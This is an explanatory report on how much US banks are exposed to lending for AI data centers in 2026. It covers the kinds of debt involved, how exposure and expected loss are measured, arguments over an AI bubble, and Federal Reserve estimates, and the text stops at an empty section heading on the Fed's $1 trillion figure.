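# US Bank Exposure to AI Infrastructure Lending in 2026

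## What are banks financing, and what counts as exposure?

American technology companies are building AI data centers partly with borrowed money, some of it from US banks. The banks give the companies credit lines, finance construction, and lend against computer chips. They also lend to the utilities that supply the electricity and to private funds that lend to the same projects. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve reported that the largest bank holding companies had "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to such borrowers, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026).

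Exposure is the amount a bank could lose if a borrower or group of borrowers failed. Banks, regulators and journalists count it differently, so the same loan can be reported as a large exposure or a small one.

### What an AI data center contains, and who owns it

An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the cables, cooling and electrical equipment that keep them running. The chips sit in tall cabinets called racks. A rack of ordinary servers often drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a current AI rack can draw well above 100. That is too much for air cooling, so many older data centers need extensive refitting before they can house the new equipment.

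*Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), describes a representative campus that draws 200 megawatts. About 167 megawatts power the computers, and most of the rest goes to cooling. Each rack holds 72 GPUs and draws roughly 142 kilowatts, so the campus can run about 1,170 racks, or about 84,000 GPUs. It uses as much electricity as 170,000 average American households. The campus costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure, and $5.6 billion for the computing equipment.

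So the equipment is about two-thirds of the cost. The rule of thumb in *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) is three-quarters for equipment and one-quarter for the building. The paper is a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Without the power infrastructure, Van Nieuwerburgh's equipment share rises to 72%, close to the BIS figure. The split matters to lenders because the parts age at different speeds. A building with a good grid connection can outlast several generations of chips.

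The large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, used to own most of their data centers. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle still own many, but they now also rent some on long leases. Specialist developers build the rented data centers, and the owner may be the developer, an infrastructure fund or a real estate investment trust (a company that owns rental property). The hyperscaler often pays for the chips itself. Neoclouds, of which CoreWeave is the best known, mainly rent out AI chips and usually carry more debt. Utilities have to provide substations and high-voltage connections, and securing the grid capacity can take several years.

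The companies that create much of the demand, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have no public credit rating. In an earlier draft of the same paper, from March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh writes that they in effect rent the hyperscalers' creditworthiness. The AI company buys computing from a hyperscaler, the hyperscaler signs the lease, and the lender relies on the hyperscaler's investment-grade rating, which means that rating agencies consider it unlikely to default. With such a tenant, a developer can borrow heavily. In the March draft, debt is 70 to 80% of the cost of the physical assets, in line with ordinary project and property lending.

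For the 200-megawatt campus, that would be $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion of debt on a building and power supply worth $2.6 billion. If the tenant pays cash for the chips, that debt is only about a quarter of the cost of the whole campus. The higher percentage, measured against the building and power supply, is the relevant one for the bank that financed the building, because its claim is on the building.

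### From cash flow to debt

Until recently, the hyperscalers hardly needed lenders. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the five big ones had historically carried much less debt relative to their assets than other American companies, because their existing businesses produced enough cash to pay for new investment. By January 2026, when the bulletin came out, the companies' free cash flow had fallen below their capital spending. The bulletin defines free cash flow as operating cash minus capital spending, so the companies were investing more than half of their operating cash but were not yet spending more than they took in.

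According to the bulletin, companies preferred borrowing to selling new shares because AI valuations were volatile, the periods in which they could sell stock on good terms were short, and new shares would dilute existing owners to fund projects that pay back slowly. Debt spreads the cost over the years in which the data center earns money. Some projects carried risks that banks and bond investors usually dislike, such as unfinished construction, uncertain power and dependence on a single tenant. This left an opening for private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and other nonbank lenders negotiate directly with borrowers and generally hold until they mature.

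The gap has widened since January. The five hyperscalers' capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh's September draft projects that it will pass $800 billion in 2026, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, as reported in EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026), found that investment by data-center builders nearly matched their operating cash flow. The two findings are consistent because the St. Louis data stop in early 2026, while Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is a projection for the full year. The St. Louis study also found that chipmakers were still funding their expansion themselves, so the new borrowing comes from the companies that buy the chips.

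The Fed's November report gives the best measure of the current scale. By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt in 2026 tied to what the Fed calls "advanced computing", compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Lichtenberg describes this as about five times as much, which is right for the totals, but the 2026 figure covers only about ten months. The monthly average rose more than sixfold. Such borrowing made up about 31% of bonds issued by investment-grade nonfinancial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023.

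AI debt is smaller relative to its market when measured by the amount outstanding than by new issuance. The Fed estimates public debt tied to advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion. The Federal Reserve's May *Financial Stability Report* (2026) counted $8.3 trillion of investment-grade corporate bonds and $1.8 trillion of riskier or unrated ones at the end of 2025. AI debt is equal to about a ninth of the corporate bond market, and most of it is very new. The true total is higher because private credit deals do not appear in public data, and the Fed says the missing amount is hard to measure.

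Investment-grade technology companies accounted for most of the 2026 issuance, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an account of the Fed report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, though the mix is broadening into private debt, structured credit and project finance. In 2025, Morgan Stanley projected that private credit would supply about $800 billion of the outside money hyperscalers would need for computing from 2025 to 2028, and corporate debt only about $200 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. Hyperscalers passed the corporate debt figure within eighteen months. They sold about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and more than $120 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, an article by Stefan Hepp of Chicago Booth, published by the school.

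This is mostly good news for the banks. If Microsoft sells a bond to a pension fund and later defaults, the fund takes the loss, and banks take no direct loss on that bond.

### The kinds of debt, and the banks' part in each

Hepp divides the debt into channels and estimates the size of each. The amounts and most of the holders in the table below are from the article. The last column describes what banks usually do in each market.

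| Kind of debt | Estimated amount | Main holders | Banks' usual part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' corporate bonds | $520 billion | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds | Arrange the sale for a fee |
| Project and data-center finance | $250 billion | Banks, alongside funds and insurers | Lend, and sell parts of the loan |
| Private credit | $200 billion | Private credit funds and their investors | Lend to the funds |
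| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Insurers, pension funds | Arrange the sale for a fee |
| Loans against chips | $35 billion | Private credit funds, banks | Lend, usually with first claim |

A corporate bond is an obligation of the whole company. If Alphabet sells one, the holder has a claim on everything Alphabet earns, including its advertising revenue, so repayment depends little on whether a given data center fills up. The banks that arrange the sale find buyers, help set the price and collect a fee. They can be left holding bonds for a while if a sale goes badly, but they usually pass the risk to investors within days.

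Project finance is a narrower category. The borrower is often a special-purpose entity, a company that exists only to own one project and borrow against it, and the loan has to be repaid from the project's rent. Banks put their own money into these loans. In *Structured Finance Is Playing a Key Role*, a note from the law firm Skadden, Coulton, Messina and colleagues (2026) list banks that make project-finance-style loans among the main sources of capital for data centers and their power supply. Hepp calls banks important providers of project loans and senior secured loans. Senior lenders are paid before other creditors if the project fails. Hepp does not say how much of the $250 billion banks hold.

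Asset-backed securities are bonds that pass on the income from a pool of leases or loans, and developers use them to pay off construction lenders once a building is earning rent. A loan against GPUs works like a mortgage. If the borrower stops paying, the lender takes the chips and sells them. But faster models replace GPUs every two or three years, Hepp writes, and nobody yet knows what a used one is worth.

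The private credit figure is the least certain of the five. Hepp describes it as a personal estimate, not an observed total. Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS also arrive at a little over $200 billion, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they count loans to companies that a commercial database labels as artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology, which is not the same as loans for data centers and chips.

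The five estimates add up to about $1.07 trillion, close to the Fed's $1.1 trillion. This match too is a coincidence, since the Fed counts only public debt and Hepp includes private loans. The banks' exposure of nearly $1 trillion is not a subset of either total. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) lists utilities and private credit vehicles among the borrowers behind that figure, along with technology companies, developers and special-purpose entities. A bank's loan to a utility would not normally appear in Hepp's table. Dividing the bank figure by the debt figure therefore does not show that banks hold nearly all AI debt.

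### One credit line, several measures

Suppose a bank agrees to lend a data-center developer up to $100 million. The developer has so far taken $30 million.

The commitment is $100 million, the full amount the bank is legally bound to lend, including $70 million the developer hasn't drawn. The outstanding balance is $30 million, which the developer has drawn and still owes. A report could correctly show the bank's exposure as either $100 million or $30 million, depending on whether it measures commitments or balances. The bank would lose at most $30 million if the developer failed now, but could lose up to $100 million if the developer drew the rest first. The gap is often wide for construction loans because the borrower draws the money in stages as the building goes up.

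If the bank then sells 60% of the line to other lenders, called syndication, its commitment drops to $40 million and its share of the balance to $12 million. The press may still describe it as a $100 million loan by that bank.

How the bank classifies the line in its accounts depends on the borrower and the collateral. Commercial and industrial loans fund a business's operations or equipment and are not secured mainly by real estate. Commercial real estate loans are secured by business property, including property still under construction. If our developer pledges the land and the building, the $100 million line is a commercial real estate loan. The same line to a hyperscaler for general corporate purposes would be a commercial and industrial loan.

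The money could also come through a nonbank lender, a financial company that lends without taking deposits. Nonbank lenders include private credit funds, insurers, and business development companies, which are investment companies that lend mainly to smaller firms. If a fund made the $100 million loan with its investors' money, the bank would have no exposure. If the bank had lent the fund part of the money, the bank would have some exposure, but its accounts would show a loan to a financial company, with no mention of the data center. None of these categories separates out AI lending, so outsiders have to estimate the AI total from the borrowers' identities, and careful estimates can differ.

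Tier 1 capital is a bank's core capital, mainly common stock and retained earnings, and it absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors do. It is the usual benchmark for whether an exposure is large. For a bank with $10 billion of tier 1 capital, our credit line is 1% of capital by commitment and 0.3% by balance.

### Expected loss

Exposure gives the amount at stake and leaves out how likely the loss is. For that, banks use a short formula:

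Expected loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed at default

Suppose the developer has a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, and the bank would lose 40% of what it was owed after selling the collateral. If the balance is still $30 million at default, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.40 × $30 million, or $240,000. If the developer has drawn the whole $100 million line, the expected loss is $800,000.

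The actual figure is probably in between. Companies in trouble tend to draw on their credit lines while they still can, so banks assume that some fraction of the undrawn part will have been borrowed by the time of a default. If that fraction is one half, the amount owed is $30 million plus half of $70 million, or $65 million, and the expected loss is $520,000.

All three factors are uncertain for AI lending. The probability of default depends heavily on the tenant, and is low as long as an investment-grade company keeps paying the rent. The share lost depends on what a half-empty data center or a used GPU would sell for, and there is little price history to estimate this from. The amount owed depends on how much of the banks' commitments borrowers draw.

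The formula also gives only an average, and better estimates of the three factors would not change that. On this one line, the bank will lose either nothing or, with $65 million owed, $26 million, but never the average of $520,000. The average becomes useful when the bank has many loans, because it can then charge enough interest to cover expected losses and keep its capital for unexpected ones.

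If our bank has a hundred such lines, all to different developers, it can expect two defaults and a $52 million loss in an average year. If the developers default independently, seven or more will default in the same year less than once in 200 years. If they instead all depend on the same thing, so that none defaults in 98 years out of 100 and all of them default in the other two, the expected loss is still $52 million a year. But in a year when they all default, the bank loses $2.6 billion, about a quarter of its $10 billion in tier 1 capital.

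Real AI loans fall somewhere between these extremes. Hepp argues that investments that look separate, such as a data-center fund and a loan to a chip-rental company, often depend on the same few tenants and on the same assumption that demand for AI computing will keep growing. The more this is true of a bank's loans, the less useful its expected loss is for judging how much it could lose in a bad year.

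## What did American Banker ask in September 2026, and is there a bubble?

On 23 September 2026 American Banker, a trade newspaper for the US banking industry, asked how much banks could lose from AI. In *AI might be in its bubble phase. How exposed are banks?*, Place (2026) wrote that banks had lent "enormous sums" to technology companies and other businesses building AI infrastructure. Place warned that if those investments failed to pay off, the banks' losses could spread to the rest of the economy.

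The headline combines two questions, how exposed banks are and whether there is a bubble. Banks' exposure to an industry can be large or small whether or not the industry is in a bubble. The Fed's figure of nearly $1 trillion, published seven weeks after the article, is relevant only to exposure. Whether there is a bubble depends on prices, revenue and how much companies are building.

### Earlier warnings in the same newspaper

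Place's article followed several others on the subject. *AI and private credit are goading banks back into the risk game*, an opinion piece American Banker published earlier in 2026, argued that the rules passed after the 2008 crisis made banks safer but didn't remove the demand for risky loans. Private credit funds met that demand, and banks now do business with the funds. AI companies want still more credit. The piece cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $2 trillion of investment-grade corporate bonds in 2026, much of it for AI, and asks whether AI companies will ever earn enough to repay what they borrow.

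The piece doesn't estimate how much banks could lose, and the $2 trillion is a poor guide to those losses because bond investors bear most of that risk. Its best evidence is a remark by Rene Jones, chief executive of M&T Bank, about private credit lending: "we don't have that full transparency, as much as we would like." A bank's chief executive has little reason to say this unless it is true.

At the end of June, the newspaper reported a warning from the BIS, which likened AI investment to the booms in canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s and internet companies in the late 1990s (Crosman, 2026, *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns*).

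In *How one bank is managing the risk that AI spending dries up*, Ni (2026) reported in July that executives at Regions Financial, a regional bank based in Alabama, said they were preparing for a slowdown in AI spending as they would for any other credit concentration. A credit concentration is a group of loans that could go bad for the same reason. A bank can limit a concentration without deciding whether there is a bubble.

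Others doubt that the damage would spread as Place warned. Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary, told a conference in Shanghai that AI might get individual companies into financial trouble but was very unlikely to cause a systemic crisis, according to *全球AI投资热背后风险多大？* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报.

### What would count as a bubble

An asset is in a bubble when its price is far above the value of the income it is likely to produce, usually because buyers expect to sell it to someone else for more. The difficulty is in estimating that value. For a business whose payments to its owners grow at a steady rate forever, a standard formula is:

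Value = next year's payment ÷ (required return − growth rate)

If investors require a return of 9% a year and expect a business's payments to them to grow by 5% a year, the business is worth 25 times next year's payment. If they expect growth of 7%, it is worth 50 times that payment. Nobody can forecast an AI company's long-run growth to within two percentage points, so two careful investors can disagree about whether the same share price is absurd.

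The stock market evidence is mixed. The Bank of England found in *All chips in!* (2025) that some valuation measures for US stock indexes were close to their dot-com peak, but that AI's effect on the economy might justify them. A few months later, Oliver Wyman judged in *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?* that the rise in share prices had not reached dot-com extremes.

Profit forecasts have since gone up. According to 樊, the Fed's November report found that US shares had become cheaper over the past year relative to the profits analysts expect, though they were still more expensive on this measure than the historical median. This is reassuring only if the analysts are right. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes the earnings expectations behind current valuations as "very ambitious". If the forecasts are too high, the optimism that the ratio is supposed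 to detect is also making shares look cheap.

For a lender, overbuilding matters more than overpriced shares. A bank that financed a data center loses nothing when the tenant's share price halves, as long as the tenant keeps paying the rent. The bank is in trouble if developers have built more data centers than customers will pay for. Overbuilding and overpriced shares often occur together, because a company with a high share price can raise money easily and is under pressure to grow. But lenders could lose money on empty buildings even if the strongest AI companies' shares held up. The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* likewise argues that the financial risks of the AI build-out go beyond short-term mispricing.

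### Canals, railways and the internet

After New York did well out of the Erie Canal, other American states borrowed to build canals in the boom of the 1830s. In the early 1840s eight states and the Florida Territory defaulted, several of them on canal debts. Britain's Parliament in the 1840s approved thousands of miles of railway that nobody ever built, and railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850. The technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002.

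The technology worked in all three cases. Trains still run on many of the lines from the 1840s, and internet traffic kept growing through the crash. Who lost money depended on who had paid for the construction. Canal losses fell on bondholders, and railway losses fell mostly on shareholders. The dot-com bust hurt shareholders of internet companies and lenders to the telecom companies that had laid the cables. Daniel Sorid, a credit strategist at Citigroup, told Fortune (2025) that those telecom companies "arguably overbuilt and over borrowed" and that it was natural for credit investors to think of them now.

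For banks, the telecom companies are the closest parallel, because they also borrowed to build expensive physical networks ahead of demand. The Fed makes the same comparison in its November report. AI investment may soon pass the telecom boom in scale, according to *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, an article about the report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. 樊 reports that the Fed also distinguishes the two booms, because until this year the hyperscalers' cash flow reduced their need to borrow.

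These precedents show that investors can lose heavily on a technology that succeeds. But the BIS list contains only booms that ended badly, so it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### What the Fed's contacts fear

Twice a year, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks people who work in finance which shocks could threaten financial stability, and the Fed publishes the answers in its *Financial Stability Report*. In fall 2025, 30% named AI as a potential shock in the next 12 to 18 months, according to WICPA's *Fed survey*, a news item from the Wisconsin accountants' institute. The share rose to 50% by spring 2026 and 87% in the fall, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026).

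The percentages come from a small survey. In fall 2025 the Fed's contacts were 23 professionals at banks and other financial firms, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025). There were 20 in spring 2026 and 23 again in the fall. The number who named AI therefore rose from 7 to 10 to 20. The last jump is unlikely to be due to chance, but the contacts are not a random sample of the financial industry.

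The 87% also doesn't measure belief in a bubble, because it covers several worries about AI. 信報財經新聞 reports that these included cyberattacks, complicated financing, and the danger that slower profit growth at AI companies would set off a general fall in the market. Someone who fears AI-assisted hacking counts toward the 87% even if they think AI shares are cheap. The 52% (12 people) who named a broad fall in the prices of risky assets are a better indicator, though such a fall could also happen for reasons unrelated to AI.

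According to WICPA, the main concern in 2025 was that enthusiasm for AI had pushed up share prices and could fade. Concern about how companies finance AI has since grown along with their borrowing.

The survey also doesn't measure how likely a bust is, because its questions are about what could go wrong. The Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats an AI bubble as a tail risk, meaning a source of losses from extremely rare events. A banker could agree that a bust is that unlikely and still put AI at the top of the list.

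### Is the revenue real?

The best argument against a bubble is that customers are paying much more for AI than they were a year ago, whereas many dot-com companies in 1999 had hardly any revenue. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The figures come from a securities filing of 2 November, which Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company had an operating loss of $567 million, so it spent about $1.03 for every dollar it took in.

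The same filing also supports the case for a bubble. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing about 144% the quarter before. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter but a loss in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

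At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would need just over 13 years to take in $895 billion. It would need a little over three years if its revenue doubled every year, and two if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter. Paying the commitments would take longer in each case, because Anthropic also has to spend some of its revenue on staff and other costs. Whether it can afford them depends mostly on its growth, but also on when the payments fall due. The companies that expect to receive this money, and their lenders, are betting on that growth too.

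Sales to AI developers can also make demand look broader than it is. Microsoft sold $24.1 billion of services to OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026). The article cites outside estimates that this was more than half, and perhaps 70%, of Microsoft's AI revenue, which implies a total of between $34 billion and $48 billion. It argues that a market is fragile when a few loss-making developers account for so much of its revenue. These developers pay some of their bills with investors' cash, so part of their spending reflects investors' confidence rather than customers' demand. The ECB adds that circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their customers, makes underlying demand hard to gauge.

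Nvidia's results are impressive, but they don't settle whether there is a bubble. The chipmaker reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, about double the figure a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The data center revenue comes from other companies' spending to build them, which shows that those companies are confident, but they would be just as confident in a bubble. Anthropic's revenue is better evidence because it comes from customers who pay to use AI.

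Some of the older evidence of weak demand looks less convincing now. According to a report from an MIT initiative, cited by Fortune in August 2025, 95% of companies' generative AI projects had failed to make any profit. Anthropic's revenue has grown about twelvefold since then. Customers may still be overpaying for tools that add little to their profits, but it would be odd for so many to increase their spending this fast if nearly all of them were getting nothing back.

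### Cash flow, and what lenders already charge

The hyperscalers' cash is the other main argument against a bubble, but that argument has weakened. In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, Furman (2026), an economist who advised President Obama, reports that the five biggest AI spenders put 95% of the cash they generated over the last four quarters into capital spending, compared with about half in 2024. He also cites figures from the data company FactSet showing that new debt paid for about 9% of these companies' capital spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. Their cash roughly covers the building, so they presumably borrow because they also have to pay for dividends, share buybacks and acquisitions.

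Klaas Knot, a former head of the Dutch central bank, also said at the Shanghai conference that debt funds about a third of AI investment. He warned, according to 证券时报, that such figures are usually a minimum because companies also make commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets.

Still, a hyperscaler disappointed with AI can stop building and could repay its debts with cash from its older businesses. This protects its own lenders, but not those who lent to a developer or neocloud that was counting on the hyperscaler's next contract. The hyperscalers' financial strength is therefore good evidence that their own bonds are safe, but much weaker evidence that the rest of AI lending is.

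Part of Furman's case against a 2008-style crisis is that investors are already nervous. Furman argues that crises come from assets everyone believes are safe, and that nobody believes this of the weaker AI borrowers. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds pay 9.6% interest, but their price has fallen so much that they now yield about 15%, leaving the first buyers with losses on paper. Insurance against a CoreWeave default costs about 12% of the insured amount a year. For Oracle, which is borrowing heavily to build data centers for OpenAI, it costs about 3%, roughly four times as much as a year ago.

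The expected-loss formula converts these prices into rough probabilities of default. If lenders lose 60% of what they are owed in a default, a 12% premium implies a 20% chance of default each year, since 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. Oracle's premium implies a 5% chance. Insurance sellers probably expect fewer defaults than these figures imply, because they also want to be paid for taking the risk.

These prices reflect investors' worry about risk, but mainly about the weaker AI borrowers. Across the corporate bond market, the extra yield that investors demand over Treasury bonds is still below its long-run median, according to 樊's account of the Fed report. High interest rates also don't prevent losses. Furman accepts that AI might not work out financially in the short run, and that investors would then lose a lot of money.

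On this evidence, demand for AI is real and growing quickly, so a pure bubble in the technology is unlikely. Overbuilding is harder to rule out because much of the construction depends on a few developers meeting commitments far larger than their current revenue.

### How a useful technology can leave its lenders unpaid

The Irish Times' *Will the US’s gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) says that nobody disputes AI's power, but that making money from it is a separate matter. If several companies offer similar models or computing capacity, they compete on price, and their customers keep much of the benefit. A hospital or software company could save a lot of money with AI while the owner of the data center it relies on struggles to pay interest on its debt.

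Competition also leads companies to build too much. Claudio Irigoyen, Bank of America's global chief economist, told the Shanghai conference that every part of the AI industry, from energy and chips to cloud computing and models, has features of a winner-takes-all market. It is rational for each company to invest to win, but together they must overinvest, because they can't all win. Goldman Sachs's chief executive, David Solomon, made a milder version of the point in October 2025, warning of "a divergence where some ventures thrive and others falter", according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Banks Warn of AI Froth as Bubble Talk Dominates Earnings* (2025).

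Suppose everyone correctly forecasts enough demand to fill $100 billion worth of data centers. Four companies each aim for 40% of the market, so each builds $40 billion worth and borrows half the cost. Together they build $160 billion worth. Two companies fill their data centers, the third fills half of its space, and the fourth finds no customers. If full data centers are worth what they cost and empty ones are worth nothing, the third company has exactly enough to repay its $20 billion of debt. The fourth company's lenders lose their whole $20 billion, even though demand matched the forecast.

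A shareholder in all four companies might still do well, because the winners' shares could rise many times over, but a bank that lent to all four would not share in that gain. At 7% interest, the three surviving companies together pay $4.2 billion a year on their $60 billion of debt. Even with no costs of their own, the lenders would need almost five years of this interest to make up for the one default.

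Lenders can also lose money when demand arrives late. A company that builds data centers for four times today's demand will fill them in two years if demand doubles every year, but in four if demand takes two years to double. Demand would still be growing by about 41% a year, which is very fast for any industry. But the company would have to pay another two years of interest before its data centers were full, and if its loan fell due in the third year, it would have to repay or refinance it with the buildings still partly empty.

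## How much have US banks lent?

Two official estimates come closest to measuring US bank lending for AI infrastructure. The Chicago Fed found that large banks had committed about $450 billion to software, energy and semiconductor companies in late 2025, of which the companies had borrowed about $150 billion. A year later, the Federal Reserve Board put the largest banks' exposure to AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion. Both figures may well be right because they count different borrowers, but neither is a total of bank loans for AI data centers.

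### The Chicago Fed's $450 billion

The Chicago Fed study, by Greg Cohen, Cooper Killen and Simon Lau, came out in February 2026. Its data come from a form on which banks with at least $100 billion in assets report their business loans to the Fed every quarter. The sample includes the US holding companies of some foreign banks but leaves out all small and mid-sized lenders. The $450 billion figure covers only commercial and industrial loans.

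The amounts are modest relative to the banks' size. At the average bank, outstanding balances were about 0.8% of total assets and 9% of tier 1 capital, while commitments were about 25% of tier 1 capital. A bank with these ratios and $500 billion of assets would have about $44 billion of tier 1 capital. It would have promised these companies about $11 billion, and they would owe it about $4 billion.

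The study relies mainly on commitments because borrowers may draw on their credit lines in a crisis. It treats the committed amount as the most that banks could lose on the direct lending it can identify. A loss that large is highly unlikely, since some borrowers would survive and the banks would recover something from the rest.

Individual banks also vary around the 25% average. Commitments to energy and semiconductor companies alone average about 16% of tier 1 capital, but they exceed 20% at around a third of the banks.

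AI-adjacent companies' share of commercial and industrial commitments rose from about 9%, or $250 billion, in 2015 to 13% in late 2025. Those figures imply that commitments to these companies grew by 80% over the decade, while commitments to everyone else grew by roughly a fifth. Not all of this growth can be credited to AI, because ChatGPT only came out in late 2022 and commitments to software companies have risen by only $41 billion since early 2022.

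### Software, energy and semiconductors

The table breaks the total down by industry. The study does not give separate commitment figures for energy and semiconductors. Software's shares of capital are approximate because they are what remains after subtracting the other two industries from the totals.

| | Software | Energy and semiconductors |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | $191 billion | $275 billion |
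| Commitments as a share of tier 1 capital, average bank | About 9% | About 16% |
| Balances as a share of tier 1 capital, average bank | About 4% | About 5% (energy 1%, semiconductors 4%) |
| Commitments rated B or below | $50 billion | $15 billion |
| Delinquent loans as a share of tier 1 capital | Under 0.5% at every bank | Under 0.15% at every bank |

The two columns add up to $466 billion, a little more than the study's total of "around $450 billion", presumably because of rounding.

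Utilities commonly keep bank credit lines as a backup for the short-term debt they sell to investors and may never draw on them in normal times, which helps explain the low balance for energy companies.

Borrowers rated B or below are highly speculative, with a material risk of default and little margin of safety. They account for about 26% of the banks' software commitments, compared with 13% of all commercial and industrial commitments. The lower-rated software companies make no profit, pay a lot of interest, and depend on new money from investors. Their share of software lending was 14% in 2019, so it was already rising before the AI boom.

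Energy and semiconductor borrowers are much safer by this measure, with about 5% of commitments rated B or below. For the three industries together, the share is about 14%, almost the same as for business lending in general. This suggests that AI-adjacent borrowers, judged individually, are about as risky as the banks' other business borrowers.

The Chicago Fed is concerned that the borrowers could get into financial trouble at the same time. Semiconductor companies depend on a few AI companies for most of their revenue, and Nvidia and Broadcom both disclose that a handful of customers account for a large part of their sales. If investors stopped funding software companies, those companies would spend less on computing, which would hurt the chipmakers and power companies that had expanded to serve them. Much more efficient AI models could also hurt chipmakers and power companies, because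 each task would need less hardware and electricity.

Delinquent software loans came to less than 0.5% of tier 1 capital at every bank in the third quarter of 2025. The study counts a loan as delinquent if it is at least 90 days overdue, or if the bank has stopped recording interest on it because it doubts that the borrower will pay. The figure looks small mainly because it is measured against capital rather than against the bank's software loans. If a bank's software loans equal 4% of its capital, delinquencies of 0.5% of capital would mean that an eighth of those loans were delinquent.

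That rate is only an upper bound. The true rate must be far lower at most banks, because the average delinquency rate for AI-adjacent industries is in line with the rate for the banks' whole portfolio. This comparison is better evidence than the upper bound that borrowers were paying in late 2025, but it is weaker evidence that they will keep paying. Many of the loans were new, and a company that has just raised money from investors can pay interest for a long time before anyone learns whether its business works.

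### What the industry codes include and leave out

The banks' form has no category for AI, so the Chicago Fed selected borrowers by their codes in the standard North American industry system, which assigns every company a number for its main line of business. It chose the codes for software publishers, data processing and hosting, computer systems design, electric power, natural gas distribution, and semiconductors and other electronic components.

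These codes include many companies that do little with AI. A company that sells payroll software counts in full, and so does a gas utility that heats homes. The semiconductor code also covers makers of capacitors, connectors and circuit boards. The study acknowledges that not all companies in these industries have exposure to AI.

Loans to utilities give some idea of how large the overcount could be. Data centers use about 8% of US power, so if a $100 million loan to an average utility is divided by electricity use, only about $8 million of it is tied to data centers. The share is higher for a utility borrowing to build a power plant for a new data center campus, and such loans are probably a growing part of lending to utilities. But most of what banks have lent to utilities over the years has little to do with AI.

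Some of the software loans could go bad because AI succeeds. If dentists replace their payroll software with an AI model, the software company may default even while data centers are full. The $450 billion therefore exaggerates what banks could lose in either an AI bust or an AI boom, since it combines loans that would do badly in one with loans that would do badly in the other.

The Chicago Fed's list also omits the industry codes for online retail, search engines and social networks, so a credit line to Amazon, Alphabet or Meta could fall outside the $450 billion, depending on which code the bank chose. Microsoft and Oracle are easier to classify because both publish software. Banks might classify a special-purpose entity that owns one data center as a landlord or a financial company.

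The $450 billion also excludes loans backed by real estate and loans to private credit funds and other nonbank lenders. According to the study, the loans to nonbank lenders are likely to add to banks' exposure but are hard to quantify from regulatory data. Lending to financial companies is among the fastest-growing parts of US banking, and the largest banks do most of it, according to the FDIC's *Risk Review* (2026), an annual report from the agency that insures bank deposits. Some of the recent growth came from banks moving existing loans into the category.

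### Loans on the buildings

The Chicago Fed couldn't separate real estate loans for data centers from other loans, so they are missing from its count. This is an important gap because a loan backed by the land and the building is often a data-center developer's main form of bank credit. Most data centers are classed as industrial property, along with warehouses and factories. About 1.6% of industrial property loans were delinquent in the third quarter of 2025, one of the lowest rates for any type of property, but that rate reflects warehouses more than data centers.

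The study cites an estimate from MSCI Real Capital Analytics, which tracks property deals, that banks lent $14.9 billion for data centers in the year to the third quarter of 2025. The study's ratios imply that the large banks have about $1.7 trillion of combined tier 1 capital, if the average bank is representative. That year's data-center lending would be less than 1% of this capital, which is consistent with the Chicago Fed's judgment that the exposure was "not material".

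That judgment may already be out of date. The study mentions a single $7.1 billion construction loan for Stargate, the data-center venture led by OpenAI, which is nearly half as large as MSCI's total for a year. S&P Global (2026) found a $4.5 billion line of credit in a deed filed in November 2025, after MSCI's period had ended. The line is secured on seven parcels of land in New Mexico for a campus called Project Jupiter. Banks may not have provided all the money for either loan. Still, a few loans this large can change the total a great deal within months.

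The $14.9 billion is also far below the $250 billion that Stefan Hepp estimates for project and data-center finance, largely because MSCI's figure covers one year of bank lending, while Hepp's covers debt built up over several years, some of it held by funds and insurers. A property database might also leave out project loans secured on contracts and equipment.

The data-center market was very strong when the Chicago Fed took its measurements. In the first half of 2025, only 1.6% of data-center space was vacant, a record low, and tenants had already leased 74% of the space under construction. A lender would worry more about the unleased 26% and about projects that developers have started since.

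### The Fed's $1 trillion

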